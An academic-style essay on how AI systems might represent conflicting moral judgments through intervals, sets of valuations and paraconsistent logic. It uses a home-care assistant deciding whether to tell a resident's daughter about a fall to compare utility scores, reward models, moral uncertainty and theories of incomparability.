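# Interval, set-valued and paraconsistent representations of conflicting moral judgments in AI systems

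## Moral conflict in an AI system and what a single score leaves out

An AI system that acts on people's behalf has to rank its possible actions, and those people often disagree, or are torn, about the ranking. Designers usually give each option a single score and have the system choose the highest, which hides any disagreement behind the scores. Some alternatives represent conflicting moral judgments with an interval or a set of scores. Others use a paraconsistent logic, which lets a system hold two contradictory judgments without having to accept every conclusion. Both approaches are more complicated than a single score, so this section first examines what a single score does and what it leaves out.

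### A fall and a confidence

An elderly resident has fallen and asks a home-care assistant, a program that watches over the resident, not to tell the resident's daughter. Suppose two values matter here, the resident's welfare (health and safety) and autonomy (the right to decide who knows what). A designer has scored each of the assistant's five options on both values, with higher scores for better options. To combine the two scores into one, the designer multiplies the welfare score by a weight w between 0 and 1, multiplies the autonomy score by 1 − w, and adds the results.

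| Option | Welfare | Autonomy | Score | w = 0.55 | w = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: tell the daughter | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| K: keep the confidence | 3 | 9 | 9 − 6w | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| U: urge the resident to tell her | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| D: tell with needless detail | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 6w | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| E: erase the record | 1 | 4 | 4 − 3w | 2.35 | 2.2 |

At w = 0.55, K scores 5.7 and T and U each score 5.3, so the assistant keeps the confidence. T and K score the same when 2 + 6w = 9 − 6w, which gives w = 7/12, or about 0.583. T wins at any higher weight, so an assistant with a weight of 0.60 calls the daughter.

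It is hard to see what would justify one of those weights over the other. A designer might be able to defend the claim that welfare matters about as much as autonomy here, perhaps a little more, but both weights fit that claim. Yet the final choice uses only the scores, 5.7 for K and 5.3 for T. The size of the gap between two scores also doesn't show whether their order depends on a guess about the weight. At w = 0.55, K leads T by 0.4, and a small change in the weight reverses their order. T leads D by 0.5, but no change in the weight can reverse their order, because D is worse than T on both values.

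The single score also leaves out U, but in a different way. Many people would try U first, and its score is always close to the highest. But U never ranks first, whatever the weight, because the better of T and K always scores at least 5.5.

A function that gives every option a number in this way, higher for better, is a utility function. Anyone who uses one assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that, for any two options A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. *Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Real numbers have both properties, so a ranking by one number has them too. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) state both conditions for choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. They also note that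 a moral theory with incomparable values would keep transitivity but lose completeness, so no numerical function could represent it. A designer who writes down a utility function has therefore decided in advance that T and K are comparable, which is one of the things in dispute.

### Scores learned from people

Designers of current systems rarely write down a weight like w. Instead, they train a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs or actions from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method for language models. Engineers first tune a model on good example answers. They then show annotators two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward function r to their choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started.

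The conflict turns into a number in the middle step. The usual assumption there is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance that one option is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the fit.

Suppose that 100 annotators compare K with T and 55 of them prefer K. The fitted difference r(K) − r(T) is then ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The reward model is the same in two very different moral situations that could produce this split. In one, all 100 annotators find the case nearly a toss-up and choose K slightly more often than T. In the other, 55 are certain that the assistant must respect the resident's request, and 45 are just as certain that the daughter must know.

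The last step can then magnify the lean. Engineers subtract from the reward a penalty for straying from the original model, with a strength usually written τ. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the response's reward, and rescales. If the original model was equally likely to pick K or T, a reward gap of 0.20 with τ = 0.1 makes it choose K about 88 percent of the time. With τ = 0.05, it chooses K about 98 percent of the time. Real training only approximates this, but a 55–45 split among people can plausibly lead the model to give the same answer almost every time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the same procedure as tilting the original distribution by the reward, and calls it a strong assumption that a single reward determines human preference.

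*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents Bradley–Terry as a deliberately minimal model that can be used without claiming that human values are literally scalar. On that view, engineers should judge a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how the resulting system behaves, and should not read its raw score as an absolute utility. That seems right as advice to engineers, but the system still optimises the proxy. Nor can anyone recover from the score the uncertainty it leaves out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the absolute reward has no intrinsic meaning as a probability, so a high reward does not indicate high confidence.

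A single score also leaves unclear whose preferences it represents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that when engineers pool many people's comparisons, they get the output of an unstated voting rule rather than a neutral "human preference". That output depends on whom they sampled and which loss function they minimised. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises the standard method for aiming at average preferences and so smoothing over legitimate differences.

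### Scores from moral theories

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty put the weight in plain view and give it another meaning. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a person can have some credence in a moral theory much as they have some credence in rain. The rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, that is, to choose the option a with the highest value of

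EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a)

where the sum runs over all the moral theories t under consideration, c(t) is the credence in theory t, and t(a) is the score of option a on that theory. Let w be the credence in a theory on which only welfare counts, and 1 − w the credence in a theory on which only autonomy counts, and the arithmetic of the home-care case stays as it was. K gets 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 9 = 5.7.

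The rule has two advantages over following the theory with the highest credence, which here means choosing T, since 0.55 is more than 0.45. First, it accounts for the stakes: K beats T by 7 points on the autonomy theory, while T beats K by only 5 on the welfare theory. Second, its verdict doesn't depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. Suppose the designer divides the welfare theory into two theories that differ over something unrelated to falls, and gives each a credence of 0.275. The autonomy theory now has the highest credence, so following that theory means choosing K.

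MacAskill and colleagues press both objections and add an argument from symmetry. In their example, Sophie is sure that she ought not to eat anything that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual matter, or about what makes something a person in the morally relevant sense. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken. If that is right, moral and factual doubt should be treated the same way, and the standard way to treat factual doubt is to maximise an expected value.

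It is also unclear where the figure of 0.55 would come from. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli observes that many people would doubt the claim that utilitarianism, the theory that one should produce as much well-being as possible, has a 35 percent chance of being true. The first reply he offers is that taking moral uncertainty seriously doesn't require naming an exact figure, since an imprecise probability will do. MacAskill and colleagues likewise write that nothing in their book depends on exact credences. They concede in a note, however, that imprecise credences would require a departure from maximising expected choiceworthiness, of whatever kind imprecise probabilities require in decisions under factual uncertainty. That concession matters in the home-care case because the verdict there depends on the exact credence.

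An AI developer could use a survey to estimate the credence in a moral theory, which Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat as a stand-in for the share of people who endorse it. But surveys ask about generic cases, and they argue that the weights should change with the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin, which many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. The robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is poor, and they give the utilitarian assessment of saving the insulin a reliability factor of just 0.1. The difference between 0.55 and 0.583 is very small compared with an adjustment of that size.

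A survey may not measure the right thing. When two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, their opinions are evidence about a fact, but when they disagree about whether to go skiing or snorkelling, it makes sense to compromise. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, argues that moral disagreement is harder because it is not obvious whether a designer should treat opinions as evidence, seek a compromise, or apply some moral principle and largely ignore who thinks what. A 55 percent share looks like a natural weight for a fair compromise. But if opinions are evidence of moral truth, the right credence could be well above or below 0.55, depending on how reliable and independent those opinions are.

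### Whether the theories share a scale

The two readings of w also differ in whether w sets an exchange rate. Whoever picks a weight on a value decides how much autonomy to give up for a point of welfare, whereas a credence measures only how likely a theory is. With credences, the formula simply assumes that the scores of different theories share a scale. Philosophers call the question of how to compare such scores the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

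Even a theory with meaningful quantities normally leaves the unit and zero point of its scores open, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the welfare scores by 1.15 does not change the welfare theory, since the ranking and the ratios between its gaps stay the same. But with a credence of 0.55 in that theory, T now scores higher than K, 5.96 to 5.95.

The effect can be far larger. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a firefighting robot with 0.99 credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a duty-based theory. The left-hand room scores −1 on the first theory and −10,000 on the second; the right-hand room scores −2 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has almost no credence. If the duty-based scores were divided by 100, it would go left. The calculation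 requires both theories to be on the same scale, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. They think the difference in magnitude is real and should not be normalised away. They propose replacing the average with something less sensitive to extremes, such as a weighted median.

Others have tried to build the common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reviews several attempts, among them the philosopher Ted Lockhart's proposal to stretch each theory's scores so that the best and worst available options lie equally far apart on every theory. One serious objection is that the relative scale of the theories' scores then depends on which options are available. In the home-care case, if each theory's worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, K wins by 0.61 to 0.58 with w = 0.55. Removing E, the option of erasing the record, stretches the welfare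 scores so that T wins by 0.58 to 0.45, even though E is worse than K on both values and nobody was going to choose it.

A later proposal equalises the variance of each theory's scores over all possible options, so the result no longer depends on which options are available. This requires a measure over the infinite set of possible options, and it is not obvious that any choice of measure is principled. Sepielli makes a more basic objection, that rules for rescaling theories' scores impose a comparison from outside and do not reveal how the theories actually compare. Some philosophers conclude that the problem is insoluble, but MacAskill and colleagues hold that such comparisons are often meaningful. Even they would need a different method for theories that supply no magnitudes, such as a Kantian ethics that only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible.

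### Two families of remedy

One response is to give up the single weight and the single scale. In the first family of approaches, the system keeps a set of valuations, each a complete way of scoring every option, such as one exact weighting of welfare against autonomy. If the weights in the set run from somewhat below 7/12 to somewhat above it, T beats D and K beats E on every valuation, while T and K stay unranked. The counterpart for uncertainty about facts is the credal set, a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. The second family works with judgments rather than scores. "The assistant ought to tell the daughter" and "it is not the case that the assistant ought to tell the daughter" may each have good support, but in classical logic every statement follows from the pair, a result called explosion. A paraconsistent logic blocks explosion, so a system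 can record both judgments and still reason about the resident's medication.

Neither family is clearly an improvement. An assistant that leaves T and K unranked still has to do something about the daughter, so it needs a rule for choosing, and the available rules disagree. Someone might be able to lead a system with an incomplete ranking, one choice at a time, to an outcome that is worse by the system's own standards. The system might also hand so many decisions back to people that it stops being useful. If it tolerates contradictions, it needs a way to determine which conclusions it can safely act on. It is also unclear how much extra computation these methods require. The hardest question is about value extrapolation, in which a system extends values learned in familiar situations to ones its training data did not cover. A system that keeps its moral conflicts open might be less overconfident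 there, or it might make the same mistakes while describing its doubts in more detail.

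## Ignorance, disagreement, incomparability and contradiction

Suppose the home-care assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that it ought to tell the daughter about the fall. At least five situations could produce that number.

First, the assistant may be ignorant. Whether it should call may depend on whether the resident hit their head, which nobody has checked, or there may be a correct weight for welfare against autonomy that the assistant doesn't know. Second, people may disagree. The daughter is certain that families should hear about falls, and the resident is just as certain that they shouldn't. Third, the options may be equal, as telling (T) and keeping the confidence (K) are when w is exactly 7/12 and both score 5.5. Fourth, the options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

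Finally, a single source may contradict itself. One clause in the care agency's policy might require staff to tell the family about every fall, while another frees staff from any duty to tell the family what a resident wants kept private. If a resident wants a fall kept private, the policy supports both "the assistant ought to tell the daughter" and its denial.

These situations call for different responses. Checking the resident's head may resolve the ignorance, but it won't fix the contradiction in the policy. If T and K are equal, the assistant can toss a coin, but that seems a poor way to treat two people who each think the matter is serious.

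### The small-improvement test

Equality is the easiest of the five to rule out. The test for it has three steps:

1. Start from the judgment that neither T nor K is better than the other.
2. Improve T slightly. In T+, the assistant warns the resident before it calls and gives the daughter the doctor's number, which raises T by 0.1 on both values, to 8.1 and 2.1. T+ is better than T at every weight.
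3. Compare T+ with K. If T+ is still not better than K, then T and K were not equal.

The last step works because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. At w = 7/12, for example, T+ beats K by 5.6 to 5.5. But suppose that every weight from 0.55 to 0.60 is defensible. K beats T+ by 5.7 to 5.4 at 0.55 and loses by the same scores at 0.60. T would have to rise by more than 0.4 on both values to beat K across the whole range.

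The test can also reveal a disagreement that a single vote doesn't show. In the earlier example, 100 annotators split 55 to 45 in favour of K. If the 55 use a weight of 0.58 and the 45 use 0.59, all 100 will prefer T+ to K, but if the weights are 0.4 and 0.8, nobody will change sides. A second vote with T+ in place of T would therefore distinguish the two cases.

The test does not distinguish incomparability from ignorance, because an assistant that knows only that the correct weight lies between 0.55 and 0.60 also cannot tell whether T+ beats K. A more considerate phone call also leaves both clauses in the agency's policy.

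### Why a small improvement may settle nothing

When people cannot rank two options, the most ordinary explanation is ignorance. On this view, which philosophers call epistemicism, one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but people cannot tell which. The view keeps rankings complete, and people do struggle to judge small differences between complicated options. An argument from language also supports complete rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports the claim that, as a matter of logic, whenever a comparative such as "better" applies to two things, one is at least as good as the other.

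Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, answer the linguistic argument with an imaginary society. In this society, ancestors "stand higher than" their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Two people from unrelated families therefore can't be ranked against each other, although nothing about their family trees is vague or unknown.

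The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) raises the main objection to epistemicism in *Hard Choices*. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still isn't tastier than the sorbet. The only question is how the desserts taste to this person now, so it is hard to see what information is missing. Chang makes the same point about a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

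This seems persuasive but not decisive. Chang allows for errors of taste by adding more cream until the pie has definitely improved. The taster can then tell the two pies apart, but might still miss a narrow difference between pie and sorbet.

Another explanation accepts what the test appears to show. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) describes the standard account, due to Joseph Raz, on which it is false that the first option is better, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equal. One might expect this if welfare and autonomy are separate values and nothing fixes an exact exchange rate between them.

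Chang objects that this leaves no rational basis for choosing. If no comparison holds between two careers, a person can only pick one arbitrarily, yet people seem to choose careers rationally. Defenders of incomparability can reply that a choice is justified as long as no available option is better. By that standard the assistant may choose T or K but not D, the needlessly detailed call. Chang answers that "not worse" justifies a choice only when it results from a comparison, and here no comparison holds.

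Chang herself thinks such options are comparable in a fourth way, which *Hard Choices* calls being "on a par". When one option is better than another, the difference between them has a size and favours one side, and when they are equal, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither side. This can happen when two options are very different in kind but close in overall value.

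In the argument for parity, K's autonomy score is lowered in tiny steps until K is clearly worse than T, and so comparable with it. Chang holds that a tiny change in one respect cannot make two very different options incomparable if they were comparable before. Reversing the steps therefore leaves the original K comparable with T, and since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par. This reasoning looks uncomfortably like the heap paradox, in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Critics also doubt that parity is a new basic relation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one attempt to define it using only "better than", "worse than" and "equal to".

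### Vagueness and permissible orderings

The philosopher John Broome explains the cases by vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases that no count of hairs will settle, and "better than" may have them too. We can hold K fixed and line up versions of T from worst to best. With weights from 0.55 to 0.60, K wins at every weight if T falls by more than 0.2 on both values, and T wins at every weight if it rises by more than 0.4. For the versions in between, Broome's view implies that it is neither true nor false that T is better, while Raz's view implies that it is false.

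Broome's main argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* (2007) sets out. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Suppose the middle zone is one of real incomparability with a blurred upper edge. For a version of T at that edge, it is false that K is better than this version, and unclear, so not false, that this version is better than K. By the principle, this version is better than K, so the edge is not blurred after all. Real incomparability would therefore need sharp edges, which a vague word like "better" is unlikely to provide.

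Several philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends Broome's conclusion without relying on the principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. This explanation is attractively simple because nearly everyone already accepts that vagueness exists. Chang objects that people could always settle a vague case by arbitrarily making a word more precise, which seems the wrong way to settle a hard choice. Broome, however, does not think that vagueness makes a choice unimportant.

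Hájek and Rabinowicz start instead from permissible preference orderings, meaning those a person may reasonably have. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are equal if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. If permissible orderings rank them differently, Hájek and Rabinowicz call the options *incommensurable* (*incomparable* in this report). They favour this account because people can often weigh the relevant considerations differently without making a mistake.

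Their account also allows for degrees. Suppose all weights from 0.55 to 0.60 are permissible and count equally. T then ranks above K on a third of them and T+ ranks above K on half, so the small improvement makes a difference but doesn't settle the choice.

If nearly all the orderings favour one option, Hájek and Rabinowicz call it "almost better". A system that treats "almost better" as "better" can go badly wrong, as their example of three orderings of four options shows (best first):

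- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3, but all three rank 1 above 4. The same construction with 101 options gives 100 orderings. Each option after the first ranks above the one before it in 99 of them, but the first ranks above the last in all 100.

Hájek and Rabinowicz choose weights for the orderings to fit value judgments they already accept, so the resulting percentages are not independent evidence for those judgments. They apply the account to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) regard degrees of incommensurability as a step forward but argue that using them to avoid that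 conclusion has serious drawbacks.

An AI designer may not need to decide between all these explanations. The same set of weights could contain one correct weight that nobody knows, several people's weights, several permissible weights, or several ways of making "better" precise. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that a theorist of vagueness could reuse their model, and compare the orderings to members of a jury, who may stand for different people or for one person's conflicting inclinations. But a designer needs to record what the set stands for, because that determines what could justify removing weights from it.

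### When more questions won't help

Isaac Levi's *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) distinguishes imprecise from indeterminate probability judgments, and the distinction also applies to moral weights. A judgment is imprecise when the person has an exact degree of belief that questioning has so far measured only roughly. It is indeterminate when the person's state of belief itself leaves several probabilities open, so there is no exact degree to measure.

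Suppose the assistant asks the resident to choose between pairs of options involving privacy and safety, and ten answers narrow the range for the weight w from 0.30–0.80 to 0.55–0.60. If the resident has an exact weight, more questions should narrow the range further. If not, later answers may change with the wording, or the resident may say that either option would be fine. A program that assumes an exact weight will still fit one to those answers.

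Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses this point to criticise inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. If Chang is right, a rational person's preferences may be undetermined until the moment of choice, and past behaviour cannot reveal a preference that did not yet exist. Goodman also cites psychological work suggesting that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people asked to choose between two things can rank them systematically differently from people asked to price them.

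A machine will probably have difficulty telling which case it is in. Inconsistent answers could come from an indeterminate preference, but also from tiredness or a badly worded question. If the answers remain inconsistent after careful questioning, that is some evidence of indeterminacy and a reason to stop asking.

### Asking a machine to recognise a hard choice

Goodman concludes that parity sets a hard limit on what AI can decide, because no single score correctly represents the options in a hard choice. His example is a hiring algorithm that must be fair to men and women. Different definitions of fairness generally conflict, and Goodman thinks some of them are on a par. People therefore have to commit to one before a machine can apply it, and he thinks delegating that decision to AI is both impossible and wrong.

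The argument counts against relying on a single score, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't keep several valuations and report that they disagree. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, draws this more hopeful lesson and proposes that designers build machines to recognise hard choices. A workshop draft, Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, describes the design in more detail. The machine could recommend either option, suggest a coin toss, or report a hard choice and pass it to a person.

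That person may then commit to one of the options. On Chang's view, committing creates a new reason, much as people who devote themselves to a project gain reasons to pursue it. The machine would then make the smallest change to its weights that puts the chosen option ahead. If the resident committed to privacy, the assistant could discard the weights from 7/12 upwards and keep the rest. Accurately predicting what the resident would commit to is not enough, since on this view only the actual commitment creates the reason. Chang acknowledges that someone who rejects parity could still use much of the design, provided they accept that rankings can be incomplete.

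In a 2026 interview with the student newspaper *Cherwell*, the philosopher Ruth Chang compares a machine that forces a ranking to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. Each choice might be acceptable, but the child loses the chance to decide who to be.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, agree that robots cannot make such commitments, but they doubt that people can easily make them on a robot's behalf. A designer can program a robot always to choose K over T, but then the robot no longer recognises that choice as hard, and it may face a new hard choice between K and a better version of T. A user could decide each case as it arises, but only if the robot stops and calls them, which limits its autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren also expect parity to be hard to learn, since training data would have to describe relations between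 pairs of options. They suggest considering a simpler policy, in which the robot treats all the options in a hard choice as good enough and tosses a coin. Chang accepts coin tosses for uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness, but not for parity.

In the home-care case, the resident has already asked the assistant to keep quiet, so passing the choice back to the resident will probably produce the same answer. The resident can commit to a private life, but this may not settle what anyone owes the daughter. Chang's proposal seems strongest when the choice mainly concerns the life of the person making it.

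### Gaps and gluts

None of the explanations of the small-improvement test covers the agency's contradictory policy, where the problem is too much support. A judgment is a *gap* if nothing supports it as true or as false, and a *glut* if it has support both as true and as false. "The assistant ought to tell the daughter" is a gap under a policy that never mentions falls, and a glut under the policy with two conflicting clauses. A system that must answer with one probability might give 0.5 in both cases, even though the two need different repairs. Adding a clause that requires staff to report falls would fill the gap, but the glut would remain until someone removed or qualified one of the existing clauses.

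Vagueness also produces gaps, since in a borderline case it is neither true nor false that T is better than K. Raz's incomparability is slightly different, because "T is better than K" and "K is better than T" are both false, and the gap is in the ranking.

Intervals and sets of valuations are meant for cases where the ranking is open because the options are incomparable, the comparison is vague, people disagree, or nobody can justify an exact credence. They are unnecessary for options known to be equal, which a single score represents correctly. They are also a poor fit for the glut. A designer could include one valuation for each clause of the policy, but each valuation would be consistent, so the set would look just like a record of two people who disagree. Paraconsistent logics are meant for the glut, and the four-valued ones have separate labels for "both" and "neither".

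## Representing values by intervals and by sets

Nobody has checked whether the resident hit their head. Suppose records of similar falls support any probability of a head injury from 0.1 to 0.3 and give no reason to choose one figure in that range. The assistant can then keep the whole range. Most methods for handling such ranges were developed for uncertainty about facts, and many of them also apply to conflicts between values.

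### Sets of probabilities

For the head injury, the credal set P contains one probability distribution for each value from 0.1 to 0.3. The *lower probability* of a claim is the smallest probability that any distribution in P gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. The same idea applies to the expected value of an option. If f(s) is the option's value in state s, then:

lower expectation of f = min Σ p(s) × f(s)

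upper expectation of f = max Σ p(s) × f(s)

Each sum runs over the possible states, and the minimum and maximum run over the distributions p in P. Suppose a doctor's visit is worth 10 points if the resident has a head injury and −1 point if not, because the visit disturbs the resident. If the probability of injury is q, the visit's expected value is 10q − (1 − q), or 11q − 1. As q goes from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected value rises from 0.1 to 2.3.

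Theorists usually assume that a credal set is closed, so that the minimum and maximum exist, and convex, so that it contains every weighted average of its members. The members that are not averages of other members are its *extreme points*, here 0.1 and 0.3. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum and maximum always occur at extreme points. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) notes that if there are finitely many extreme points, it is enough to calculate with those.

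When evidence E arrives, the standard rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) is to update each member of the set separately, replacing p(X) with p(X and E)/p(E). Any member that gave E a probability of zero is dropped. Suppose the resident reports a headache, which has a probability of 0.8 after a head injury and 0.2 otherwise. The member that started with a 0.1 probability of head injury moves to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and the one that started at 0.3 moves to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63.

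In machine learning, the set often comes from several trained models. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, describe running several models on the same input and using the lowest and highest predicted probabilities as bounds.

### Sets of valuations

Isaac Levi applied the same approach to values. *Value Structures* (2012), a chapter of his 1986 book, treats moral principles, professional obligations and personal ideals as constraints on the permissible ways of evaluating options. These constraints rarely leave only one permissible evaluation. In his example, Jones owes Smith money and accepts a duty to repay it. This duty ranks paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying, but leaves open whether one is better than the other or they are equal. According to another chapter, *Choice and Foreknowledge* (2012), all of a person's commitments together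 determine the set of permissible evaluations.

In the home-care case, suppose that the commitments of the resident, the family and the care agency allow any weight w on welfare from 0.4 to 0.7. Each weight gives one valuation. Every score is linear in w, so each option's lowest and highest scores are at the ends of this range.

| Option | Score | w = 0.4 | w = 0.7 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
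| T: tell the daughter | 2 + 6w | 4.4 | 6.2 | [4.4, 6.2] |
| K: keep the confidence | 9 − 6w | 6.6 | 4.8 | [4.8, 6.6] |
| U: urge the resident to tell her | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| D: tell with needless detail | 1.5 + 6w | 3.9 | 5.7 | [3.9, 5.7] |
| E: erase the record | 4 − 3w | 2.8 | 1.9 | [1.9, 2.8] |

The five options form ten pairs. All the valuations rank T above D and rank E below the other four options, which settles five pairs. The other five remain undecided because their order changes somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. For example, T overtakes U at 0.55 and K at about 0.583.

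### What an interval leaves out

A system that stored only the intervals would lose one of the five settled rankings, that of T above D. The intervals are enough to rank E last, because its highest score, 2.8, is below every other option's lowest score. But the intervals for T and D overlap from 4.4 to 5.7, so from the intervals alone, T could be anywhere from 1.3 points worse than D to 2.3 points better. In fact, T is exactly 0.5 points better at every weight, because the two scores rise and fall together.

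The same loss occurs with probabilities. In a standard example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue lies between 0 and 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. The probability of drawing one or the other is exactly 2/3, but that doesn't follow from the two intervals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the interval as a summary of a belief and the set as the belief itself.

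The summary is enough for a designer who only wants to know the worst possible value of T, which is 4.4. But to compare options, the system has to keep the valuations, or at least calculate the range of the difference between each pair of options.

### Which preferences a set can represent

One can also work in the other direction, starting from an incomplete ranking and asking whether some set of valuations would produce it. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, conceded that a person may be unable to rank every pair of options. They suggested that a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" could cover such cases, but did not develop the idea.

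Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a theorem that does so. The ranking in question covers lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The full statement appears in a draft that circulated under a pseudonym, Manolo (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, and has these conditions:

- **Outcomes.** The outcomes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes qualifies.
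- **Reflexivity and transitivity.** Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and the ranking is transitive.
- **Independence.** If p is at least as good as q, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves that ranking.
- **Continuity.** If each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the limits.

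A ranking satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a closed, convex set of continuous utility functions such that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q on every function in the set. Lottery p is strictly better than q if its expected utility is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one.

The proof is geometric. Independence means that the ranking of p and q depends only on the difference p − q. The differences for which p is at least as good as q form a convex cone, because scaling one up or adding two together gives another. Continuity makes this cone closed. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function that never falls when the change lies in the cone.

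The theorem shows that someone who gives up completeness can keep the rest of expected utility theory, but not that anyone's values should be incomplete. It also excludes some rankings, such as the circular ones that can arise when a system treats "almost better" as "better".

The set is unique only up to certain changes. The ranking stays the same if we add an average of two members to the set, multiply one member by a positive number, or add a constant to one member. For example, doubling every score at w = 0.7 raises the top of T's interval from 6.2 to 12.4 but doesn't change which rankings are settled and which are open. The end points of an interval are therefore meaningful only if the valuations share a scale, whereas unanimous rankings don't require one.

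Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) extends the approach to cases where the probabilities are also indeterminate. Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and obtains a convex set of expected utilities in which an outcome's value may depend on the state of the world. At least one member of the set must pair an ordinary probability distribution with an ordinary utility function.

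### What averaging loses

One way to simplify a set is to average it. The average of the weights from 0.4 to 0.7 is 0.55, the single score that made the assistant keep the confidence. That score is consistent with all five settled rankings, but it also ranks the five open pairs without showing that they were open. Manolo observes that nobody can recover the original preferences from single utilities of this kind.

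Averaging probabilities can also remove a judgment that everyone shares. Suppose two judges agree that two claims, X and Y, are independent, meaning that learning one is true wouldn't change the probability of the other. The first judge gives each claim a probability of 1/3, and the second gives each 2/3. Their probabilities that both claims are true are therefore 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the average probability of each claim alone is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. Under the averaged probabilities, learning that X is true raises the probability of Y from 1/2 to 5/9.

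That increase is reasonable if one of the judges is right and nobody knows which, because if X turned out to be true, that would favor the judge who thought it likely. But it makes no sense as a summary of what the judges jointly believe.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, raise the same objection to convex credal sets. A coin has some fixed probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.5, and its tosses are independent. A convex set that contains the distributions for 0.1 and 0.5 must also contain their equal mixture, which gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads-then-tails a probability of 0.17. Someone who bets at those odds will pay $13 for a ticket worth $100 on two heads, and will sell for $25.50 a ticket worth $150 on heads-then-tails. If the true probability of heads is p, an opponent who takes the other side of both bets has an expected profit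 of −250p² + 150p − 12.5 dollars. This is zero at 0.1 and 0.5 and positive between them, with a maximum of $10 at 0.3.

Levi required convexity because he thought that someone torn between two distributions should not rule out possible compromises, and he counted every weighted average as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* finds his argument for this unclear. Kyburg and Pittarelli would drop the requirement, which seems right wherever independence matters. For the weights in the home-care case, convexity is mostly harmless, since averaging valuations never changes a ranking they all share. It can still change which options rank first. If U scored 5.6 on both values, it would lose to K at w = 0.4 and to T at w = 0.7 but win between about 0.567 and 0.6.

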